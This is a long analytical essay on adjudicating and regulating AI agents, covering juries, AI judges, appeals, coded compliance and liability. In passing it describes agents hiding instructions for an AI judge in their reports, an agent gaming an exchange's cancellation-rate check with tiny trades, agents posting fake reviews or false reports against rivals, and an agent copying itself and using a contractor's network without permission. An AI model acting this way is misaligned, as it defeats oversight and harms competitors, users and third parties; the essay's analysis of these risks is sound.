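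A cheap first vote is still useful because many disputes don't require philosophical judgment. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes concerned outcomes that someone had proposed before the event was over. A second reviewer would help with the minerals deal, where the facts were plain, but less with the suit, because the reviewer would face the same contested word.

### Panels of human validators

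Chaffer would send a contested slashing to human validators instead. The usual argument for trusting a panel more than one person is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each of five jurors is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

A panel of five jurors deciding by majority is right when three, four or five of them vote correctly. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the panel is right 68% of the time, and a panel of 31 such jurors is right about 87% of the time. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, a panel of five is right 32% of the time, and adding jurors lowers that figure.

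The theorem also assumes that the validators judge independently. If five validators all rely on the same misleading summary of the evidence, they will make the same mistake, and the panel will be no more accurate than one of them.

The panel can be clearly right or wrong about whether the box was empty. If it predicts how a court would apply a statute, a later judgment can at least show whether the prediction was correct. But if it judges by an ethical framework on which people disagree, there may be no independently correct answer.

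Suppose 60% of a booking platform's members think it wrong to hold five tables, and the other 40% see no harm in it. A panel of five random members will condemn the agent 68% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as before, but now it measures luck in the draw. If two agents do exactly the same thing and face separate panels, the chance that they get opposite verdicts is

2 × 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 43%.

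A larger panel would make the verdicts more consistent by following the majority more closely. Whether the majority should decide is a separate matter.

The choice of panel can matter more than its size. If 70% of restaurant owners and 30% of diners condemn the practice, a panel of five owners will punish the agent 84% of the time and a panel of five diners 16% of the time. Chaffer would select validators "via staked reputation tokens", so influence would go to people who already have a good reputation in the scheme. These people may know the market well, but they may also run agents that compete with the accused.

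Kleros and similar services draw on volunteers who may have no training, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), whereas professional arbitrators have a reputation to protect. Schuh would let a court admit only jurors with a certain credential, such as a dentist's licence. That could raise *p* in a dispute about dentistry, but whoever issues the credential would control who sits on the jury. It is also hard to say what credential would qualify someone to judge fairness or honesty.

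An early Kleros case shows how awkward the choice of judge can be, because Kleros was a party to the dispute and its own jurors decided it. Kleros had invited people to build a list of dog pictures and offered a reward to anyone who slipped in a picture that clearly showed something else. Someone called Ricky got a photograph of a white cat in snow onto the list. Kleros refused to pay, arguing that the picture did not show the cat clearly enough, and the jurors agreed. Chaffer and colleagues nonetheless see the case as an example of a community settling the meaning of "clearly" through open argument.

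### AI judges

A jury that needs several days can't keep up with agents that complete thousands of transactions an hour. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding AI judges to smart contracts. An ordinary smart contract can check whether a report arrived on time, but not whether it is any good. An AI judge would read the work and the contract's constraints, then return a pass or a fail for the contract to act on. The paper also proposes that agents post a bond before high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently.

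Negligence is a legal standard, so the AI overseer would be doing what courts do. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that AI judges would need protection against manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide and test the judges. An accused agent could hide instructions to the judge in its report.

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture would let an AI model evaluate only "semantic" clauses, such as a duty to act reasonably, and leave "deterministic" ones to ordinary code. This keeps the model from miscounting a payment, but the drafter still has to decide which clauses need interpretation.

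In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran compared GPT-4o with real judges. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the conviction fitted precedent. Precedent strongly influenced the model and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

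Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 and the judges had to decide which state's law applied, under either a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants agents to know what to expect. They are weaker evidence about contested norms, because the second experiment had to use a case with a correct answer in order to score the responses. Some of the judges may also have departed from the law because they thought it led to an unfair result. That is a fault in a judge who should follow a clear rule, but it is useful in a panel meant to notice when a rule produces bad results. Rephrasing a question can also change a verdict, as it did in Purushothama's and Choi's tests of other models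 and questions.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models with web access to settle 259 Polymarket disputes, using only information from before UMA's decision. The models agreed with UMA in 71% to 90% of cases. This score treats UMA's decision as the right answer, so a model that correctly rejected the minerals deal would have scored lower.

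In the same paper, Wen and colleagues also tested whether software can tell which cases are hard. They showed four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked whether each market had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Disputes seemed to arise mostly from events that nobody had foreseen when writing the rules. These models are now old, but a newer one would also lack information about the future. A platform therefore can't expect to find all its hard cases by scanning its rules in advance.

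Using several AI judges may help less than it seems. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns of a "legal monoculture", in which many agents share a few underlying models and therefore the same biases. Five judges built on one model could make the same mistakes, which would violate the jury theorem's assumption that they judge independently. The accused agent might also run on that model and share the judges' biases.

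### What a court supplies

Courts are slow and expensive, and Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer questions about AI agents only long after the event. But courts offer several protections that the alternatives provide only in part.

| | Token jury | Human validators | AI judge | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A public record, if the owner is watching | Depends on the scheme | Can be immediate | Required before judgment |
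| Hearing | Usually written evidence | Possible | Written arguments | Both sides can answer the case |
| Reasons | A vote count | Possible | Easy to produce, hard to trust | Expected in contested cases |
| Appeal | A larger jury, for a fee | Depends on the scheme | Another model or a person | A higher court |
| Precedent | Informal | Depends on the scheme | Can read earlier rulings | Guides or binds later judges |
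| Authority | The parties' consent | The parties' consent | The parties' consent | Public law |

Notice and a hearing are the easiest safeguards to add, because a platform can send the owner the charge and the evidence and wait for an answer. Giving reasons is harder. An owner can't learn from a jury's vote count whether the agent's offence was holding five restaurant tables or cancelling them late, and so can't tell what to change. A model can write a fluent explanation in seconds, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

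A panel needs to explain its decision for the decision to be useful as precedent. If it explains that an agent may hold several tables if it tells the restaurants, other owners can adjust and a later panel can apply the same principle. A guilty verdict reported only as a three-to-two vote gives them no principle to apply. Chaffer and colleagues draw on work by Federico Ast, the founder of Kleros, and Bruno Deffains, who hold that a legal order needs public, stable and impersonal rules that can resolve ambiguity and adapt over time. A series of unexplained votes could be impersonal without meeting most of these requirements.

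Private deciders can get their authority from the parties' consent, as ordinary arbitrators do. Countries that have joined the New York Convention of 1958 enforce one another's arbitration awards, but their courts can refuse if the losing side had no proper notice or could not present its case. A smart contract that already holds the deposit can enforce a decision without that court review. The parties' consent also can't bind outsiders, such as the seller in Munich whose rival posted false reviews. Chaffer and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe decentralised justice as a way to enforce decisions within the law, not as a replacement for legal authority.

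### Punish first, hear the appeal later

Supporters of automatic penalties can reply that the first decision doesn't have to be perfect. A program or an AI judge could impose a provisional penalty within seconds, and anyone who objected could appeal to a human. Most cases would end quickly, and people would review only the ones someone appealed.

Public law sometimes lets officials act first and hold a full hearing later. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before they stopped a person's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let them stop disability benefits before the full hearing. The court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and what that hearing would cost the government. It thought that people on welfare were more likely than people on disability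 benefits to be left with nothing, and that disability decisions relied more on medical records. These cases limit governments, not private platforms, but the same considerations make sense for both.

On that approach, a provisional fine is often defensible. If a program wrongly takes $400 and returns it with interest nine days later, the owner has lost little. A provisional suspension is harder to defend, because an agent that earns $200 a day loses $1,800 in nine days, and winning the appeal doesn't bring back its customers. A competitor that files a false report, as some of Ye and Steinhardt's agents did, avoids competing with the suspended agent for those nine days, even if every appeal succeeds.

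The reply also assumes that people who are wrongly punished will appeal. Schuh concedes that "nothing forces a losing party to appeal". In that design, an appellant must pay for a larger jury, post a bond and add to a bounty. At $5 a juror, moving from three jurors to seven takes

$35 + $35 + $5 = $75

up front. The bond comes back later, but few owners would put down $75 to recover a $50 fine. Suppose a program issues 1,000 penalties and 100 are wrong. If a fifth of those owners appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals correct 16 mistakes and leave 84.

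Free appeals would bring in more of the missing cases. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires all but the smallest online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal or prohibited content, and to keep a free complaints process open for at least six months. Platforms can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to automated systems. Free appeals also attract groundless complaints, so a platform needs enough reviewers to handle those as well as the valid ones.

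A penalty scheme could go further and freeze the disputed money instead of taking it, then release it automatically if nobody rules by a deadline. The burden of delay would then fall on the platform, which can hire more reviewers, rather than the owner, who can't. Some guilty owners would get their money back. Expulsion over a contested norm should normally wait for a hearing, because both the loss and the chance of error are high. In the meantime, the platform can still block a dangerous transaction without first deciding that the agent deserves punishment, much as a court can issue a temporary order before it rules.

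## The limits of compliance by code

Hearings and appeals help when a program gets a case wrong. Suppose instead that a program made no mistakes, and that it detected and penalised every breach of the rules it enforced. Lawyers call this perfect enforcement, a term that also covers software that prevents every breach in advance. The argument for it looks simple:

1. People and companies, and the AI agents that act for them, should obey the law.
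2. Code can secure obedience.
3. Therefore, the more of its law a society puts into code, the more lawful it becomes.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that regulators may be unable to monitor all AI systems, because the systems are opaque and widespread, and that building compliance into them could be cheaper. This hope is older than AI, and Guenther, in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, places it in a long history of attempts to perfect legal norms. Guenther is critical of what success might do to a democratic state. O'Keefe and colleagues have doubts too, and think that AI agents should probably not obey the law perfectly, at least when it comes to many ordinary laws.

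### Laws that assume patchy enforcement

Lawmakers have always known that the police would miss most minor offences and overlook some of the rest. Suppose a legislature sets a $200 fine for an offence that police catch one time in 50. The average cost of committing it is

$200 / 50 = $4.

If a program catches every offence, the average cost rises to $200, even though the law hasn't changed. To keep deterrence at its old level, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $4. The first premise, that people should obey the law, therefore needs qualifying, because lawmakers may never have meant to impose the burden that the text creates when a program applies it every time.

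Hartzog and colleagues conclude that inefficiency is valuable in itself. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that automates one of these should deliberately keep human effort in the others. In Modesto, California, red-light cameras recorded about 40 possible violations each morning. A police officer spent a few hours checking them and rejected roughly 20%, often because the photograph was poor or the car had only just crossed the line. Iowa City went much further and drafted an ordinance that allowed automated traffic surveillance only if an officer saw the offence and issued the ticket on the spot, which gives up nearly all the savings from automation.

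Patchy enforcement also lets bad laws fade away. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and many have since repealed. Custers compares breaches of the law to genetic mutations, which are usually harmful but occasionally show a species a better way to live. The comparison is meant to show what legislators and courts lose if nobody ever breaks the law, not to establish a right to break it. Schneier, in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, quotes an essay that makes the same point about Minnesota, which effectively banned homosexuality until 2001 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. With perfect enforcement, the people who changed voters' minds might have been in prison.

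Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* sets out the obvious reply that perfect enforcement of a bad law would annoy so many people that legislators would have to improve it. This is plausible for laws that burden nearly everyone, though voters may oppose the enforcement rather than the law. In 2015, 59% of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported a ban on red-light cameras, and the rule about red lights stayed the same. The reply is much weaker for a law that burdens a small or unpopular group, since most voters would never feel its effects.

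### A bot that enforced data-protection law

Europe has already had a test of nearly automatic enforcement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to almost every website, but regulators check very few of them. Many sites load fonts from Google Fonts, a free library on Google's servers, so each visitor's browser sends Google their IP address. A German court ruled in 2022 that this breached the GDPR. Site owners can avoid this by copying the fonts to their own servers.

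An Austrian lawyer then used software to find sites that still loaded fonts from Google, and sent their owners letters threatening to sue. According to EFDPO's *Information event about Google Fonts in Austria* (2022), the lawyer demanded €100 in damages and €90 in costs from each owner. Hardly anyone would go to court over €190, but a thousand such claims add up to €190,000, and software makes each extra letter almost free.

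Merane and Stremitzer, in *Automated Private Enforcement* (2025), followed 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries for two years and compared changes in Austria with those elsewhere. Max Planck Law's summary of the study, also titled *Automated Private Enforcement*, reports that alleged non-compliance in Austria fell by 22.7 percentage points, or half, within three months. Some website owners reacted to a letter they received, others to news that letters were being sent.

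That is good evidence for the second premise, at least for a breach that software can detect and an owner can easily fix. It also shows that the first premise leaves out the effect on people running small websites, for whom a rule that regulators had barely enforced suddenly became expensive. EFDPO objected that a claimant has to establish the conditions for damages in each case, and knew of no sign that anyone had done so. The owners could at least refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, which automatic slashing would not have allowed.

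Most data-protection rules are harder to check than the source of a typeface. For *Automating Website Registration for Studying GDPR Compliance* (2024), Kubicek, Merane and colleagues built a program that visited 660,000 websites and signed up wherever it could. About 33,900 sites sent it emails, and it flagged 12,605 of those sites (37.2%) as potential violators. But Kubicek and colleagues say the program produces too many false positives for enforcement agencies to use it. If a fifth of its flags were wrong, automatic fines would penalize about 2,500 innocent sites.

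Full enforcement could also punish people for failing to do the nearly impossible. *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) argues that the GDPR's core duties on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult, perhaps impossible, to apply to AI systems. A language model doesn't store a person's details in one place where somebody could delete them. A program that applied those duties strictly might penalise most AI agents in Europe.

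Some evidence also suggests that mass enforcement discourages lawful conduct. Under an American copyright statute, companies send millions of automated notices a day demanding that websites remove material. *Privacy and Legal Automation* combined a survey with an analysis of 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received such notices, and found chilling effects on a range of online activities.

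Weak enforcement can still do harm. The GDPR requires companies to explain their use of data in clear language, yet *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2024) found that German privacy policies became less readable on average after it took effect. Companies did better where the data regulator had more money. Patchy enforcement protects small websites, but also companies that bury their data practices in long legal documents.

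### Legality and legalism

The conclusion of the argument equates lawfulness with obedience. Diver, writing for COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, distinguishes legalism from legality. Under legalism, laws are commands from above and people simply follow them. Legality also gives people a part in making the rules and in arguing about what a rule ought to mean in a particular case. A legalistic country could therefore have no breaches of the law even though its people had no say in it.

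Law and code differ partly in how they act on people. Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who led the COHUBICOL project, uses the word "normativity" for the way a law or a technology induces, enforces, inhibits or rules out behaviour, whether or not the effect is good. A speed-limit sign and a speed bump both slow traffic. A driver can ignore the sign and explain to a court later that the passenger was in labour, but the bump works the same way whatever the driver's reason for speeding. A written rule takes effect only when someone reads it and decides that it applies, which gives the person affected a chance to object. Code acts as soon as its conditions are met, so the person has no chance to object first.

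Diver also stresses that any coded rule is only one interpretation of the law. Lawyers misread the law too, but their clients can ask another lawyer, whereas someone using a government website may not realise there is an interpretation to dispute. Diver's example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit claimed online. In a 2023 report, the Child Poverty Action Group found that the software departed from the legislation in several ways. The software also did not let staff use small workarounds that might have helped, such as accepting a claim early when fairness called for it. The group thought better design could have avoided some of these problems.

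Even when a challenge succeeds, the ruling can be hard to turn into code. If a court rules that a program implements a statute incorrectly, the judgment is written in ordinary language, and a programmer has to interpret it. That programmer probably works for the agency that lost the case. Diver concludes that coded rules should never have legal force of their own.

The objection is serious, but it compares code with law at its best. Very few people go to court over a $50 fine, so a program that comes with a free hearing could offer more legality than a written rule that people can't afford to contest. Diver accepts that some coded versions of law help people, for instance by making it easier to learn their rights.

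### Breaking a data rule in an emergency

Suppose an elderly man has an AI agent that manages his appointments and prescriptions. A coded rule forbids it to share his health data unless it has a record of his consent. He collapses and stops responding, and the agent calls an ambulance. The dispatcher asks what medication he takes, but the agent has no record of his consent, so the rule forbids it to answer.

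Telling the dispatcher would break the coded rule but probably not the law. The GDPR permits the use of health data to protect a person's vital interests when that person cannot consent. The programmer left out this exception and can add it.

Now suppose that he is awake, his speech is slurred, and he tells the agent not to tell anyone. If he understands what he is refusing, the exception doesn't apply, and the agent should respect his wishes. If a stroke has confused him, the exception may apply. Even a doctor in the room might hesitate to say which is true, and no programmer could have settled the question in advance.

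The objection from legality is much stronger against code that blocks the disclosure than against code that penalises it, as long as someone can reverse the penalty. Blocking the disclosure settles the question against the man, and no court can repair that if he dies. If the code only penalises disclosure, the agent can still give the dispatcher the list, and its owner can argue afterwards that the breach was necessary, a defence many legal systems accept when someone breaks the law to prevent a more serious harm. The size of the penalty also matters. An agent built to avoid losses might keep quiet if speaking would cost its owner $5,000, even when a panel would almost certainly return the money.

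Letting AI agents breach a norm when the breach is justified is riskier than letting people do so. A thief who invents an emergency to get someone's medical records has to fool one nurse at a time, but a story that fools one AI agent may fool every copy of it. The designer could limit the danger by allowing emergency disclosures only to a verified ambulance service.

Hartzog and colleagues defend room to disobey the law for the sake of human freedom, arguing that people who can't break the law aren't really choosing to obey it. An AI agent has no obvious claim to that freedom, but its user does. If agents come to handle most of people's bookings, payments and messages, a rule that no agent can break will in practice be one that no user can break.

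### Obeying the check instead of the law

A program can guarantee only what it measures. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records that it stopped, because its wheels stopped turning. An operator who accepted that record as proof of obedience would be practising codified compliance, which means treating a system as obeying the law if it passes a set of coded checks.

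The car's error is innocent, but companies can make the same substitution on a large scale. In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger examined the software that firms buy to manage their legal risks. Programmers' choices become the firm's working version of the law, and managers tend to trust the results without being able to inspect the assumptions behind them. This tendency is known as automation bias, and Hartzog and colleagues cite research that found people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect the system is faulty.

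Other companies know that the check and the law differ, and exploit the difference. The sociologist Doreen McBarnet calls this creative compliance, which means following the letter of a rule to defeat its purpose. American accounting practice once let a company keep another entity's debts off its books if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied at least 3% of that entity's capital. The energy company Enron set up many such entities and hid much of its debt in them before it collapsed in 2001. The threshold was precise enough to write into code, so Enron's advisers knew exactly how little outside money they needed.

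AI agents could do this more cheaply. Take an exchange that slashes the deposit of any agent that cancels more than 95% of its orders. An agent places 1,000 orders and cancels 970, so its rate is 97%. It then buys a single share in each of 22 tiny trades, which brings the rate down to

970 / 1,022 ≈ 94.9%.

The 970 cancelled orders still mislead other traders as much as before. An agent that learns by trial and error could discover, without being told to cheat, that small trades make the penalties stop. If the exchange adds a minimum order size, agents will look for a way around it.

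Jeremy Sklaroff's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* explains why the parties to a private contract usually cannot close every gap by adding conditions. A smart contract needs fully defined terms, so the parties have to work out in advance everything that might affect their deal. Ten independent yes-or-no events can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the drafters have to think of the ten events first. In a shorter version for CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), Sklaroff writes that fully defining the terms at the outset is expensive and usually impossible.

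The parties to an ordinary contract can avoid much of this cost by using a loose standard, such as "commercially reasonable efforts", or by overlooking a breach. A buyer whose reliable supplier delivers a day late after a storm will often say nothing, while a smart contract would take the supplier's deposit. AcaWiki's *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, a summary of work by the sociologist Karen Levy, adds that people sometimes write terms they know no court would enforce, simply to set expectations.

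Sklaroff's view has some historical support. In the 1970s, companies began to exchange orders through a system called electronic data interchange, and commentators predicted the end of paper contracts. The system cut some costs, but people went on making the agreements and kept their flexibility.

A smart contract can easily allow for forgiveness, for example by giving the buyer 24 hours to cancel a penalty before it takes effect. That would let the buyer spare the supplier's deposit, but it would not help with the loose standards, and the traders misled by the 970 orders have no such option. Inflexibility does the most harm when conditions change quickly, because a check that matched a rule's purpose last year may no longer do so.

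### Bias and coded leniency

A defence of human discretion has to consider who receives leniency, because officials don't overlook everyone's offences equally. Hartzog and colleagues quote the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh on police who single out drivers because of their race. Officers often use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes, and Joh argues that widespread automated enforcement would remove many opportunities to do this.

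Code can also discriminate. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. But code has the advantage that an auditor can test it for this bias in a way nobody can test a police officer, by sending the agent the same request a thousand times under men's and women's names and comparing the answers.

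Designers can also code leniency. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A platform could issue a warning before the first fine, or cap the fines for one burst of activity. A cap alone would prevent the hundreds of tickets that a single commute produced in Hartzog and colleagues' experiment with programmers. These measures address much of the complaint about automating laws that were written with patchy enforcement in mind.

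Tolerance margins work less well once agents know about them. If a program ignores speeds of up to 55 km/h in a 50 zone, an agent told to save time will drive at 55. The designer could keep the margin secret, but then owners would have no fair notice of what the program punishes. A random margin would treat identical acts differently. Of the three options, a published margin seems best to me in most cases, because it makes legislators state how much they will tolerate instead of leaving it to each officer.

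A person still has to decide when unforeseen circumstances call for leniency, and that takes time. If the officer in Modesto needed three hours for 40 cases, each took an average of four and a half minutes. At that rate, a program that flagged 10,000 acts a day would require 750 hours of review daily, or about 94 people working eight-hour days. A platform could staff such reviews only for large penalties and doubtful rules.

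### Hard limits for government agents

Most arguments for leaving room to disobey concern citizens. They look different when the government breaks the law, because many laws exist to protect citizens from officials.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the threat of later punishment is less of a restraint on governments than on companies. Officials often have legal immunity or an employer that pays damages for them, and in the United States a president can pardon federal crimes. The government also has far more money for litigation than the people who sue it. Legal systems therefore rely heavily on preventing unlawful acts through injunctions, oaths, supervision and rules that require several people to approve a decision.

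AI agents could weaken those protections. A human official may refuse an illegal order because of conscience or fear of prison or a hearing in Congress. An agent that only does what its superiors intend has none of these motives. In the Robodebt case, a welfare agency collected debts by a method that its own lawyers had called unlawful. If ordered to do the same, such an agent would send the debt letters. A law-following agent would refuse, and the agency would have to find people willing to do the work.

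A hard limit can also cause harm. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers who depend on it. The rule that an attack must not cause excessive civilian harm is also about as difficult to code as any legal rule. Hard limits are easier to justify when refusing does little damage and the prohibition is clear, such as a ban on searching a home without a warrant when no emergency exception applies.

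An agency that can retrain its AI agent can remove a hard limit on what the agent will do whenever that limit becomes inconvenient. The limit therefore protects citizens only if someone outside the agency, such as a court or an independent inspector, has to approve any change to it.

### Where codified compliance holds up

A rule can be precise and still be unsuitable for codified compliance, as with speed limits. The best candidates are rules that lawmakers would want to enforce every time, that people almost never have good reason to break, and for which the condition the code checks is nearly the same as the one in the rule. Good examples are software that keeps drones out of the airspace around an airport and a lock that stops a payment agent from using an expired authorisation. Levy's example is a stock trade, where a computer can verify the relevant events.

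Rich (2013) discusses "digital preemption", in which a government or company programs a device so that nobody can use it to break the law. Rich regards drunk driving as one of the easiest crimes to prevent in this way, since the harm is severe and the law defines the offence largely by a measurement of blood alcohol. But even a car that won't start for a drunk driver raises constitutional and practical problems, and it could strand someone who has been drinking and needs to escape an attacker.

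Compliance by code works worst for rules such as the bans on market manipulation and unfair lending. For these rules, the check measures a proxy for the wrong, agents gain by exploiting the difference between the two, and people who accept the rule still disagree about which acts break it. Many data-protection duties have the same problems, although they look like technical requirements. For example, a program can confirm that a person ticked a consent box, but not that they understood the question.

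## Who is liable when an agent or its rulebook goes wrong

Someone who ticked a consent box without understanding it may later sue, and a log showing that the agent passed its checks doesn't make up for their loss. Such a lawsuit is about liability, a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by compensating the victim. A penalty, by contrast, can apply even if nobody suffered a loss. Algorithmic liability is the legal responsibility of people and firms for what automated systems do. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't pay damages, so the claimant has to sue a person or company behind it.

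### Routes to a responsible person

In the earlier example, an agent's false reviews cost a camera-lens seller in Munich €20,000 in orders. We assume here that the Singapore firm both built and deployed the agent, and that the agent's user in California had told it only to increase sales.

The Munich seller could argue that the firm was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss it should have foreseen. A formula based on a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand treats skipping a precaution as negligent if

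*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it would reduce the chance of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose the firm could pay someone €3,000 a year to check what its agent writes about other businesses, and this would cut the yearly chance of a €20,000 loss from 20% to 2%. The precaution is worth 0.18 × €20,000 = €3,600, so the firm should have taken it.

Courts seldom have such exact figures, and a claimant who can't inspect how the agent works may struggle to show which precaution would have worked. English and German law also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the seller would probably rely on unfair competition law instead.

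Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A kettle that shocks people is plainly defective, but an agent that writes one false review in 10,000 tasks may not be, because it may be as reliable as anyone can currently make it. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product, so claimants often plead both product liability and negligence. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) begins with negligent entrustment, a theory normally used against someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they should know is dangerous.

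Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a human employee of the Singapore firm had written the reviews, the seller would not need to show that the firm had supervised badly. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and an employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, which software can't do. Courts could extend the rule by analogy, but they would have to decide what counts as a wrong by a program.

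Agency law makes a principal answerable for what an agent does with the principal's authority. American agency law requires an agent to be a person and treats a program as a tool, but whoever uses the program is often still answerable for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong answers about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Agency law fits less well when a program does something nobody authorised, such as inventing reviews.

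A company can also be at fault itself. Under English criminal law, a company is often guilty only if a senior manager had a guilty mind, and there may be no such manager if the company left the decision to software. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated an offence. This approach fits AI developers better, because a company's culture affects how it tests and supervises its agents. The Florida Attorney General is suing to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

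### Wrongs that depend on intent

Some wrongs require a particular state of mind. Under the English law of malicious falsehood, a claimant normally has to show that whoever published a false statement knew it was false, didn't care whether it was true, or had some other improper motive. If the agent wrote the reviews, there may be no person with that state of mind, because the firm's engineers had never heard of the Munich seller and the user never saw the reviews.

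Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this gap in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that companies should not escape liability by replacing people with programs that have no intentions. They want courts to apply objective standards, either presuming an intention from conduct or asking whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. Under the second standard, the Munich seller could win by showing that a competent firm would have expected an agent told only to "increase sales" to try fake reviews, and would have prevented it.

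Their solution works well for compensation. It works less well where only intent separates a wrong from ordinary business, as when telling spoofing from orders cancelled in good faith.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a program's owner "knew". In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its price data. A trading program owned by the firm B2C2 then sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened.

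The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when the program lacked enough market data, and the judges found that he had not been trying to exploit other people's mistakes. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

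The majority's approach depended on the program being deterministic, so that the same inputs always produced the same outputs and the programmer's choices explained the trades. With a language model, the engineer's choices would explain much less, because the engineer can't know when training it what price it will offer months later. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular trade. It also resembles the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour.

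### Telling the agents apart

A claimant may have to work out whose agent caused the harm before anyone can argue about fault. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a person who lets an AI agent improve their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the change.

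Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an agent's act to a person or company, a link that someone seeking compensation needs. Thick identity separates agents from one another as stable units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity too, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and a sanction can't change an agent's behaviour if it falls on a different agent.

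Even when every company involved is known, the model provider, system provider and deployer may each bear only part of the responsibility, which the law firm Ashurst calls the "many hands" problem. If the Singapore firm had bought its model from one company and its software from another, each of the three could blame the others. Courts can often hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves later. But this helps the Munich seller only if at least one of the three companies was legally at fault.

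Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, so a victim could trace the act to the A-corp's owners. The A-corp would gradually develop a "thick identity", meaning that the agents running it would have the same goals. Those agents would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with agents that had the same ones. A-corps that chose these agents badly would run out of resources.

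The proposal would solve much of the tracing problem if the law made registration compulsory. The prediction about thick identity is harder to rely on, because a badly run A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed. An owner could also put $1,000 into an A-corp and let it take risks that might cost other people $1 million. Arbel and colleagues say owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but the victim would then have to prove something close to negligence again.

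*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a simpler approach from researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They borrow from medieval English law on animals and classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody answerable controls them. In their scheme, New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because it is low risk and has an obvious owner who has to fix its mistakes. A system that prioritises patients in an emergency room is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of developers have copied is a fox, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf.

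Farrar treats a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI had built those agents and was running them, so in terms of responsibility they look more like pit bulls that had escaped their owner.

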